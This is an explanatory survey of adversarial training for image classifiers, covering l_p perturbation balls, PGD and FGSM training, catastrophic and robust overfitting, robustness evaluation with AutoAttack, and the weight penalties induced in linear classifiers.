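# Training Classifiers on l_p-Bounded Adversarial Perturbations: Effects on Robustness, Accuracy and Learned Features

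## Adversarial examples, l_p balls and the basic terms

Adversarial training makes a neural network harder to mislead. For each training image, an algorithm searches for a small change that the current network handles especially badly, then trains the network to give the changed image its original label. The change must stay within a fixed limit, which in most of the research is an l_p ball, the set of all images within a given distance of the original. Networks trained this way resist small changes better than networks from standard training, which uses only unaltered images. However, they usually classify ordinary images less accurately, and they rely on different properties of the image. Most of this research concerns image classification.

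### Classifiers, representations and features

A classifier is a function that assigns an input to one of a fixed number of classes. An image classifier's input is a list of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel for a grey image and three (red, green and blue) for a colour image. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers divide these values by 255, so the scale runs from 0 to 1 and the smallest step is 1/255.

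A neural network computes its answer in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function to the results. The last layer produces one score per class. The softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that sum to one, which researchers treat as probabilities. The network predicts the class with the highest probability. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is for an image whose label is known. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and about 4.6 when it is 1%. Standard training minimises the average loss over the training images, in the hope that the loss will also be low on new images from the same source.

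A layer's representation of an input is the vector of activations the layer produces for it. A feature is a function of the input that the classifier can use as evidence for a class, such as whether an image contains a pointed ear, which is evidence for "cat". Within a representation, a feature corresponds to a direction, and the representation's component along that direction gives the strength of the evidence.

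Earlier work had mostly looked for features in single neurons. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) collected the images that most strongly activated one unit of a layer, then the images that scored highest along a random direction in the same layer. The images within each set shared recognisable traits, both for a network trained on MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, and for AlexNet, a photograph classifier. They concluded that the whole space of activations carries the meaning, rather than single neurons. They judged this by looking at rows of pictures, which is not a strong test, but the result gives a reason to define features as directions.

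### The discovery of adversarial examples

The same paper introduced the term "adversarial example". Szegedy and colleagues tested an assumption that seemed safe for computer vision, that a network which classifies an image correctly will also correctly classify any image imperceptibly different from it. Given an image x and a wrong label, they looked for the smallest perturbation r that made the network assign that label to x + r, while keeping the pixel values of x + r between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is hard, so they used a general-purpose numerical optimiser to minimise a weighted sum of the size of r and the loss for the wrong label.

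The search succeeded for every network and every sample they tried. With AlexNet, they turned correctly classified photographs into nearly identical ones that the network labelled "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065. If this is the root-mean-square change per pixel value, as in their MNIST experiments, it is less than two steps on the 0–255 brightness scale.

Adversarial perturbations do far more damage than random noise of similar size. On MNIST, perturbations with an average distortion of 0.065 reduced the accuracy of one network with two hidden layers of 200 units to 0%, whereas random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors. Some of the perturbed images also fooled other networks. When Szegedy and colleagues tested the images made for this network on another with layers of 100 units, it misclassified 20.3% of them. A third network, built on different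 principles, misclassified only 2.7%, compared with 0.8% for images with random noise.

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that adversarial examples arise because networks behave almost linearly in their inputs. Thousands of changes, each too small to notice, can then add up to a large change in a class score if they all push it in the same direction. The paper also introduced an attack that takes much less computation, because it needs only the input gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel value. The attack moves every value by the same small amount ε, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. On GoogLeNet, another photograph classifier, an ε of 0.007 was enough to change the predicted class of an image. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, the attack raised the error rate of a simple classifier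 to 99.9% and that of a stronger network to 89.4%. The stronger network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. People can still read the altered digits without difficulty, since MNIST images are almost purely black and white.

In adversarial training, an adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses the term more broadly for any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, including a spam image made from scratch, which has no original to compare it with.

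### Norms and balls

The word "slightly" needs a measure. Let v be the perturbation, a list of n differences v_1, …, v_n between the altered image and the original. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the general formula for its l_p norm, (|v_1|^p + … + |v_n|^p)^(1/p). Three cases matter here:

- The l_1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, |v_1| + … + |v_n|.
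- The l_2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, the ordinary Euclidean length.
- The l_infinity norm is the largest single change, the value that the formula approaches as p grows.

The l_p ball of radius ε around an image x is the set of all inputs x′ for which the l_p norm of x′ − x is at most ε. An attacker may choose any point in the ball that is a valid image, with all its pixel values between 0 and 1.

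An l_infinity limit lets an attacker change every value in the image by up to ε at once, which typically produces a faint texture over the whole image. An l_2 limit allows many small changes or fewer larger ones, but it restricts large changes heavily because doubling a change quadruples its contribution to the squared norm. Under an l_1 limit, each change counts in proportion to its size, so a few large changes count the same as many small ones with the same total. Attacks under this limit tend to produce scattered pixels of conspicuous colour.

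An l_1 ball permits concentrated changes, but an attack on a network with standard training usually doesn't need them. In *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) kept the l_1 budget fixed and capped the change to any single value. They tested 18 combinations of attack, dataset and network, all with standard training. With caps of 32/255 or less, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their original success, while the largest single change fell by a median of 80%. The results for adversarially trained networks were more mixed.

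### The sizes in numbers

Three datasets recur throughout this research. CIFAR-10 consists of 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and ships. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in 100 classes, with 600 images per class. ImageNet is a far larger collection of photographs, and researchers normally use a version with 1,000 classes. A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, while an ImageNet photograph at the common resolution of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528.

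The public leaderboard described in *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set the radii that most papers now use. In the l_infinity norm, these are 8/255 for the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet, where 1/255 is one step in pixel value. In the l_2 norm, the radius for the CIFAR datasets is 0.5. For l_1 attacks, Shirian and colleagues used radii of 4 on CIFAR and 20 on ImageNet.

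| Ball | Largest change to a single value | Change per value if spread evenly over all 3,072 | Greatest possible l_2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| l_infinity, radius 8/255 | 8 steps | 8 steps | 1.74 |
| l_2, radius 0.5 | about 127 steps | 2.3 steps | 0.5 |
| l_1, radius 4 | 255 steps (in up to four values) | 0.33 steps | 2.0 |

The figure of 1.74 is √3,072 × 8/255, the l_2 length of a perturbation that moves every value by the full 8/255. It is about three and a half times the usual l_2 radius of 0.5. Within that radius, an attacker could change only 254 of the 3,072 values, or about 8%, by 8/255. Neither ball contains the other, because the l_2 ball excludes a change of 8/255 in every value but allows one value to move by half the full range. The l_infinity ball excludes a change that large.

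A radius means little without the norm and the image size. The l_infinity radius on ImageNet is half the CIFAR radius, but changing every value by 4/255 gives a perturbation with an l_2 length of about 6.1. This is three and a half times the CIFAR figure, because an ImageNet image has 49 times as many values.

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and invariance

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that it labels correctly at every point in the ball around the image, so an image counts as an error if even one perturbation in the ball succeeds. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy because the ball includes the unperturbed image.

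Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for a network of realistic size. The problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, as Croce and colleagues note, so no known method solves it efficiently in general. Researchers instead run attacks, such as the gradient-based search PGD (projected gradient descent) or the standard ensemble AutoAttack, and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a weak attack can miss adversarial examples and make the network appear more robust than it is.

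*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) averaged both accuracies over the 186 robust models listed in RobustBench. The newest CIFAR-10 models date from 2024, so the averages summarize the models accumulated to date, not the best current ones.

| Dataset and ball | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l_infinity, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-10, l_2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% |
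| CIFAR-100, l_infinity, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% |
| ImageNet, l_infinity, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% |

The average model in the first row misclassifies about 13 of every 100 test images without an attack, and an attacker can make it misclassify another 34. The higher robust accuracy in the second row is consistent with the smaller l_2 length of the perturbations there, but the comparison is rough because the two rows cover different models.

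A network is invariant to a change in its input if the change leaves its output or representation the same. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) describe the ball as a set of changes to which a good model should be invariant, and adversarial training as a way to build in those invariances. Correct classification throughout the ball guarantees only that the predicted class stays constant. The representations in earlier layers may still shift, by an amount that has to be measured experimentally.

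### Why researchers chose the l_p ball

Researchers measure perturbations with l_p norms partly for convenience. A computer can evaluate an l_p norm very quickly, which matters, according to *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), because attacks measure the size of a perturbation many times. Norms are also easy to analyse mathematically.

The other part concerns labels. If every image in the ball shows the same thing as the original, the original label is correct for all of them, and nobody needs to check the altered images during training or testing. For the l_infinity norm, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier should not respond to a perturbation in which every change is smaller than 1/255, because an 8-bit image file discards differences that small. This argument does not cover the radii now in use, which are four and eight times as large. For these larger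 radii, Croce and colleagues rely on values from the literature, chosen on the judgement that the true label should stay the same. It mostly does, although researchers have found exceptions.

Another reason to prefer l_infinity to the other norms comes from Goodfellow's *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), which compared MNIST digits with one another and with noisy copies of themselves. By l_1 and l_2 distance, a digit could be closer to a digit of another class than to its own noisy copy. The l_infinity distance between one such pair, a 7 and a 9, was 0.996, almost the maximum, so an l_infinity ball of any ordinary radius around one digit would exclude the other.

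The l_p ball is only a proxy for what looks the same to a person, and researchers who used it said so early on. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) wanted the set of allowed perturbations to capture perceptual similarity. They took the l_infinity ball as a "natural notion" of it and left fuller notions to future research. Carlini and Wagner likewise declined to say which distance was best.

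Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting a picture by one pixel is a subtle change to a person but a large one in any l_p norm. Along a sharp edge between black and white, the shift changes pixel values by the full range, about 32 times the usual CIFAR radius. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) makes the same point about slight rotations, and adds that the norms weight all pixels equally although some, such as those that form edges, matter more to people. Conversely, images at the same l_2 distance from an original can look very different from one another. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reports a behavioural study in which no value of p from zero to infinity fitted human judgements, and neither did several more elaborate measures. The best approximation was p = 3, which hardly anyone uses. The set of changes that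 people fail to notice may not have the shape of a norm ball.

How much this matters depends on the purpose. It matters a good deal for security, because Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real system whose attackers would need the altered input to be indistinguishable from the original. For example, someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Croce and colleagues accept that resistance to small l_p perturbations is "necessary but not sufficient" for robustness. They defend studying it partly on other grounds, including that robust networks can be used for new tasks and to make a network's decisions easier to interpret.

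## How training on worst-case perturbations works

Standard training lowers the loss at the centre of each l_p ball, where the unperturbed image lies. Adversarial training lowers it at the worst point of the ball. Let θ be the network's weights, L(θ, x, y) the loss for an image x with label y, and δ a perturbation. Mądry and colleagues wrote the objective as a minimum over a maximum:

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_(‖δ‖_p ≤ ε) L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

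E stands for the average over all images and their labels, which training approximates by the average over the training set. The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the images it produces. Objectives of this form go back to the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s.

If the inner maximum, the largest cross-entropy loss in the ball, is below the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.69), then the correct class has a probability above one half at every point in the ball, and no permitted perturbation can cause a misclassification. However, researchers have to approximate this maximum, as they do with robust accuracy.

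### One training step

PGD supplies the approximation. Take the l_infinity ball with ε = 8/255, a step size α of 2/255 and ten attack steps. For one image, training then proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a random starting perturbation δ, with each value between −8/255 and 8/255.
2. Run the network forward on x + δ to obtain the loss, and backward to obtain the input gradient.
3. Move every value of δ by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss: δ ← δ + α · sign(∇_x L).
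4. Project δ back into the ball by setting any value above 8/255 to 8/255 and any value below −8/255 to −8/255. Clip the image x + δ to the valid range from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the attack has taken ten steps.
6. Compute the loss on the final x + δ with the original label, and change the weights θ to reduce it.

In practice, the computer attacks a whole batch of images in parallel and updates the weights once for the batch.

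Suppose the perturbation of one pixel value starts at +3/255 and its gradient stays positive. The perturbation grows to +5/255, then +7/255, then +9/255, which the projection cuts back to +8/255. It stays there unless the gradient changes sign. A perturbation that starts at −8/255 needs eight steps to reach the opposite edge, so ten steps are enough to cross the ball. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of the same size on CIFAR-10. They ran the attack only once per image in each pass through the data, because each pass gave the image a new random start.

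The weight update treats δ as a constant, although the worst perturbation depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and δ is an exact maximiser of the inner problem, because the gradient at that δ then gives a direction that lowers the maximum. Neither condition holds here, since common network layers have kinks and PGD finds only approximate maximisers. Mądry and colleagues nevertheless saw the loss on perturbed images fall steadily during training.

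They also tested the approximate maxima by starting PGD from 100,000 random points in the ball around each of several test images. The searches ended at widely separated points with almost the same loss, and there were no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would find perturbations with much higher loss.

### What the attack costs

Each attack step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, and so does the weight update. Training with a ten-step attack therefore takes eleven forward and eleven backward passes per update, compared with one of each in standard training. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) put the usual slowdown at about the number of attack steps. They cited 80 hours for the original PGD training on CIFAR-10 and cut a seven-step version to 69 minutes with faster training techniques, such as lower-precision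 arithmetic.

### The step and projection in the l_2 ball

The signed step suits the l_infinity ball. A small step s changes the loss by approximately g_1s_1 + … + g_ns_n, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. If each input value may move by at most α, this sum is largest when every s_i has size α and the same sign as g_i, however small g_i is.

An l_2 limit instead caps the length of the whole step at α. The best step then points along the gradient itself, s = α · g / ‖g‖_2, so values with larger gradients move further. The projection leaves the perturbation unchanged if its l_2 length is at most ε, and otherwise multiplies every value by ε / ‖δ‖_2. With ε = 0.5, for example, a perturbation of length 0.625 shrinks to 80% of its size. The random start comes from the l_2 ball, and the rest of the procedure stays the same.

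### Adversarial training as data augmentation

Image classifiers usually train with data augmentation, which randomly flips or crops each picture but keeps its label, so the network learns to ignore such changes. Adversarial training also adds altered pictures with unchanged labels, and Tsipras and colleagues discuss the popular view that this makes it the "ultimate" form of data augmentation.

Unlike random crops, which a program could prepare before training begins, PGD perturbations depend on the network's current weights. The algorithm must therefore recompute them at each update, and one that fooled the network early in training may be harmless later. Each perturbation is also close to the worst change in the ball rather than a random one.

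If adversarial training were only a form of data augmentation, it should improve clean accuracy, as other augmentation does. Tsipras and colleagues tested this by training on subsets of different sizes. With few training images, adversarial training did raise clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. The advantage shrank as they added images, and eventually the adversarially trained networks had lower clean accuracy than the normally trained ones. The augmentation view therefore describes the procedure well but correctly predicts its effect on clean accuracy only when data are scarce.

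An obvious compromise is to train on clean and perturbed images together. For a mixing weight λ between 0 and 1, the loss for one image becomes

λ · L(θ, x, y) + (1 − λ) · max_(‖δ‖_p ≤ ε) L(θ, x + δ, y)

Setting λ = 1 gives standard training and λ = 0 gives pure adversarial training. Mixing in the clean loss has a limited effect because the ball contains the clean image, so the maximum loss over the ball is never below the clean loss. Tsipras and colleagues found that clean accuracy still declined with stronger attacks when their batches included clean images. TRADES, a widely used variant, combines a clean loss with a separate penalty that encourages robustness.

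A model can also start with standard training and switch to adversarial training later, as Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) did in *Ignition Phase*. They reported that this used 8–25% less computation than adversarial training throughout, with better clean accuracy and equal or better robustness. It uses less computation because the early epochs (passes through the training set) need no attack.

### Sudden collapse with single-step attacks

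Training needs even less computation if one attack step is enough. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single signed step of size ε from the unperturbed image. Training with it requires two forward and two backward passes per update. Mądry and colleagues found that, at the usual CIFAR-10 radius, networks trained this way resisted FGSM but had no robustness to PGD.

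Wong and colleagues obtained robust networks by starting the single step from a random point in the ball. They tested each network with a 50-step PGD attack, repeated from ten starting points.

| Training on CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255, no random start | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| One step of 10/255, random start | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
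| One step of 16/255, random start | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| PGD with seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

The zeros in the table are cases of catastrophic overfitting, Wong and colleagues' name for a sudden loss of robustness during single-step training. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) describes one such run, in which accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0% around epoch 23, while accuracy under FGSM, the training attack, jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Anyone who monitored only FGSM accuracy would have thought that the network had become far more robust.

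They attribute the collapse to a loss of local linearity. A single signed step finds the worst point in the l_infinity ball if the input gradient is the same throughout the ball. They measured how nearly this holds using the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random nearby point, which is 1 for a linear function and about 0 for unrelated directions. This cosine fell sharply at the collapse. On a strongly curved loss surface, the loss can be high inside the ball but low where the single step lands. Training then lowers the loss at that point and leaves the model vulnerable to other perturbations in the ball.

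Wong and colleagues had suggested that the random start helps by making the perturbations more diverse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing every PGD perturbation to a corner of the ball, where each value is exactly +ε or −ε. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, against 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so perturbations from the interior were unnecessary. They argued that the random start helps because it shortens the perturbation. With a step of 10/255, the typical change per value is about 7/255 instead of 8/255, and the linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances. When they stopped both runs before any collapse, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no randomness reached 45.4% under PGD, almost the same as the 45.6% with a random start. The argument also accounts for the third row of the table. A step of 16/255 is as wide as the ball, so every value reaches the edge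 wherever it starts, and the perturbation has its full length again.

The random start only postpones the problem. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it extended the workable radius from 6/255 to 9/255, with 0% robust accuracy at 10/255. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that in longer runs the random start delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to about epoch 70. Later remedies include stronger noise and attack steps that adapt during training, and *SORA* (2026) surveys some of these remedies. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, penalises the network when gradients within a ball point in different directions.

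*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, just before the collapse, the attack step lowers the loss on a few training images instead of raising it. Penalizing these examples prevented the collapse in its experiments. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the FGSM perturbation to a backdoor trigger, a pattern that a network has learned to associate with a fixed label. In its experiments, predictions for perturbed images of the same class were much more similar after FGSM training than after PGD training. The comparison is consistent with the high accuracy of collapsed networks under FGSM, but similar predictions alone don't establish how the trigger forms.

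Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the network's weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. A running average of the weights stayed robust throughout. Along the straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, the training loss varied by at most 7.5%, but robustness fell by 69–77%. Gradient descent on that loss therefore does almost nothing to reverse the drift. Clean accuracy improves because the single-step attack has become ineffective, so the network is in effect training on clean images.

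Pan's remedy resets the weights to their running average whenever robustness on held-out images drops by more than eight percentage points. Combined with a modified single-step method, it reached 50.45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, about the same as the 50.49% from multi-step training with averaged weights, in roughly half the time. Half the runs of the modified method collapsed without the reset, and none of four did with it. However, the reset was triggered in only one of those four runs, so the evidence for it is limited. It also fails with plain FGSM training, where the averaged weights eventually drift too.

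The starting weights may also affect whether training collapses. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) reports that FGSM training was stable when it updated only a small part of a pretrained network. On Caltech256, a photograph dataset, training did not collapse at radii below 16 or 24 on the 0–255 scale, depending on which part was updated. A network trained from scratch collapsed at a radius of 8, but it had a different architecture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining.

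### Robust overfitting

Training with multi-step PGD avoids the sudden collapse but can still overfit gradually. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that after a certain point, robust accuracy falls on test images while it keeps rising on training images, which they called robust overfitting. By contrast, long runs of standard training rarely hurt test accuracy.

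| Dataset and ball | Best robust accuracy during training | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l_infinity, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10, l_2, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100, l_infinity, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, l_infinity, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the best result came shortly after epoch 100, when the training schedule first reduced the learning rate, which controls the size of the weight updates. Schedules that reduced it more gradually gave smoother curves, with a lower peak and the same decline afterward. Larger networks also overfitted.

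The simplest remedy is early stopping, or keeping the weights from the most robust epoch. With it, plain PGD training matched the 56.6% robust accuracy that TRADES had reported as an advance. Both figures are somewhat inflated because the epoch was chosen using test results. Choosing it on separate validation images avoids this problem. Rice and colleagues also tried penalties on large weights and several kinds of data augmentation, but none clearly beat early stopping. Adding unlabelled images could do better, although the results varied widely from epoch to epoch.

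Two recent accounts explain what the network learns during the decline. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, compared the 10,000 hardest and 10,000 easiest CIFAR-10 training images. When the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, robust accuracy began to rise on the hard training images and fall on the test images, while accuracy on the easy images barely changed. Lee and colleagues concluded that the network was memorising the labels of hard images. In support of this, they found that removing hard images partway through training raised test accuracy in both standard and adversarial training, with a larger gain in adversarial training.

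Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, studied features shared by several classes, such as wheels, which are evidence for both "automobile" and "truck". For each class, they computed how much each feature in the last representation contributed to the class score on adversarial examples, then compared these profiles between classes. The overlap between profiles increased until the most robust checkpoint, at epoch 108 of 200, and was lower at the end of training. A wheel helps the network rule out birds and frogs, but it also raises the "truck" score on a picture of a car. Once the training loss is low, the network can reduce it further by relying less on wheels, but this makes it less robust on new images.

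This second account rests mainly on a correlation between shared features and robustness, though Wei and colleagues also prove a version of it in a simplified model. It does explain why soft labels help. A soft label spreads some probability over similar classes, so the network is penalised less for finding evidence of "truck" in a picture of a car. When Wei and colleagues trained with soft labels from another network, the overlap between classes hardly changed from the best checkpoint to the last. Lee and colleagues also soften labels, in proportion to each image's difficulty. The two accounts are compatible, since a network could memorise hard images while relying less on shared features.

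The damage mostly affects how the network classifies perturbed versions of an image. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) tracked test images that were robust at the best checkpoint but no longer robust at the last. The network still classified them correctly without a perturbation, but its accuracy fell steeply as the perturbation grew.

A larger ball makes the problem worse. Wei and colleagues saw only a mild decline with ε = 2/255 and a much stronger one with 8/255, and Lee and colleagues found that models appeared to memorise more of the hard images as ε increased. In *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2026) derived a related result for linear classifiers on idealised data: when data are scarce, the choice of penalty on the weights matters more as perturbations grow.

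### False robustness and how researchers test for it

A weak attack can overstate a network's robustness. In Pan's experiments, a collapsed network had 86% robust accuracy against a three-step PGD attack, but a ten-step attack broke it. This is an example of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist in the ball but the input gradients don't lead the attack to them.

Gradient masking can arise when the score of the correct class is far above the others. The cross-entropy gradient shrinks exponentially with this margin, so the loss surface becomes nearly flat and a short attack stalls before it reaches an input that the model misclassifies. Some defences that process the image before classification also cause masking by breaking the chain of derivatives. Rice and colleagues recount that in 2018 many published defences turned out to depend on masked or otherwise obscured gradients,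 and that stronger attacks defeated them.

Even without masking, measured robust accuracy depends on the attack. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. Figures from researchers who chose their own attack settings could therefore be hard to compare.

AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, fixes the settings in advance. It combines four attacks:

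- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that raises the cross-entropy loss and adjusts its own step size.
- APGD-T runs a similar search towards particular wrong classes. Its loss uses rescaled differences between class scores, which avoids the vanishing gradient of a very confident network.
- FAB-T looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a particular wrong class.
- Square Attack changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help. It uses only the network's outputs, so masked gradients do not hinder it.

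An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. If Square Attack succeeds on many images that the gradient-based attacks missed, the gradients are probably masked. For Pan's networks, FAB-T and Square Attack together lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.02 percentage points beyond the two APGD attacks, which suggests that the gradients are not masked.

Two methods can rank differently depending on the attack used to test them. Under 50-step PGD, Pan's method scored 54.63% on CIFAR-10 and LIET, an earlier single-step method, scored 55.97%. Under AutoAttack, Pan's method scored 50.45% and LIET scored 49.99%. These scores are four to six points lower than under PGD, and nearly all of AutoAttack's success on Pan's networks came from its APGD attacks, which are gradient-based. This is evidence against the conjecture that gradient-based attacks could hardly improve on PGD.

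RobustBench, the leaderboard of Croce and colleagues, runs AutoAttack on all entries at the same radii. It excludes defences that AutoAttack cannot test fairly, namely those with random components, input gradients that are zero almost everywhere, or an optimisation procedure that runs at test time. If a more specialised attack finds further errors, the leaderboard can list the lower robust accuracy.

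PGD training has held up well under scrutiny. Andriushchenko and Flammarion point out that formal verification has confirmed the robustness of small adversarially trained networks, and that participants in public challenges failed to break larger ones.

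## What the perturbation ball does to a linear classifier

For a linear classifier, a short formula gives the worst perturbation in the ball exactly, and we can use it to work out which weights adversarial training keeps and which it removes. Attacks such as PGD can only approximate the worst perturbation for a neural network.

### The worst perturbation of a linear score

A linear classifier for two classes, labelled +1 and −1, computes a score w·x + b. Here w·x is the sum of the input values x_i, each multiplied by a weight w_i, and b is a constant. The classifier predicts the class whose label matches the sign of the score. For an input with label y, the margin y(w·x + b) is positive if the prediction is correct and negative if it is wrong.

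A perturbation δ changes the margin by y(w·δ). Hölder's inequality, a standard result about norms, limits the size of this change:

|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q · ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The l_q norm with this q is the dual norm of the l_p norm. Some perturbation in the ball always reaches the limit, so the lowest margin in a ball of radius ε is

y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖_q

The l_infinity ball pairs with the l_1 norm of the weights, the l_2 ball with their l_2 norm, and the l_1 ball with their l_infinity norm. For example, take an input with label +1, the weights w = (0.6, −0.3, 0.1) and ε = 0.1:

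| Ball | Worst perturbation | Dual norm of w | Fall in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| l_infinity | (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1) | l_1 norm, 1.0 | 0.100 |
| l_2 | (−0.088, +0.044, −0.015) | l_2 norm, 0.678 | 0.068 |
| l_1 | (−0.1, 0, 0) | l_infinity norm, 0.6 | 0.060 |

The formula is exact unless the pixel limits of 0 and 1 restrict the attacker. An input is robust if its margin exceeds ε‖w‖_q. Equivalently, the l_p distance from an input to the decision boundary is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖_q (Zhao, 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence*).

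The l_1 norm of the weights grows with the number of inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that if n weights have average size m, an l_infinity attack moves the score by εmn. For a CIFAR image and a radius of 8/255, that is about 96 times the average weight size, although no input value changes by more than about 3% of its range. They trained a linear classifier with logistic loss to separate handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of clean images and 99% of those attacked with ε = 0.25.

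For a neural network, the formula holds only approximately. Near a given image, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input replaces w, and the loss can rise by about ε times the gradient's dual norm.

### How the ball penalises weights

Logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, is log(1 + exp(−margin)). It rises as the margin falls, so the worst loss in the ball occurs at the lowest margin:

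log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b) + ε‖w‖_q))

Adversarial training of a linear classifier can therefore minimise this expression directly, averaged over the training data, without running an attack. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, proved more generally that, for convex losses, the worst case always lies at one of the two extreme scores, w·x + b ± ε‖w‖_q.

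Under an l_infinity ball, the extra term is ε times the l_1 norm of the weights, so each unit of weight adds ε to the term, whichever feature it is on. Suppose a feature has an average value of η in the direction of the correct class. Adding a small weight h to it raises the average margin by hη and lowers the worst-case margin by hε, so the weight helps, roughly, only if η exceeds ε. A feature below this threshold gets no weight, however many similar features there are.

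An l_2 ball lets every informative feature keep some weight, because raising a feature's weight from zero to a small h increases the l_2 norm by only about h²/(2‖w‖_2), which is negligible compared with the gain of hη. The l_2 norm also favours spreading weight across features. A single weight of 1 and a hundred weights of 0.01 both have an l_1 norm of 1, but their l_2 norms are 1 and 0.1.

Statisticians have long used l_1 penalties to remove weak weights, a practice called l_1 weight decay in neural networks. Weight decay adds a multiple of the l_1 norm to the loss, whereas adversarial training puts the norm inside the loss, where it has less effect once the classifier is confident. When an example's worst-case margin is 0, its loss rises at a rate of 0.5 per unit that the penalty subtracts from the margin. At a worst-case margin of 5, the rate is about 0.007. Weight decay stays at full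 strength even when every example has a large margin.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained neural networks on MNIST and got good results from adversarial training with ε = 0.25, but l_1 weight decay on the first layer left the network with more than 5% training error even with a coefficient of just 0.0025. They also warned that if the model is too simple to fit the data well, the adversarial penalty may never fade, which would make the fit worse.

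### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues used the l_infinity penalty to explain why robustness can reduce clean accuracy. They constructed an artificial classification problem in which the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature, x_1, equals y with probability c (0.95 in their main example) and −y otherwise. Another d features are independent of one another given y, and each is normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

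When d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of one weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 weak features has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01. Its mean is three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, so a classifier that uses only the sign of the average has a clean accuracy of about 99.9%, compared with 95% for one that uses only x_1.

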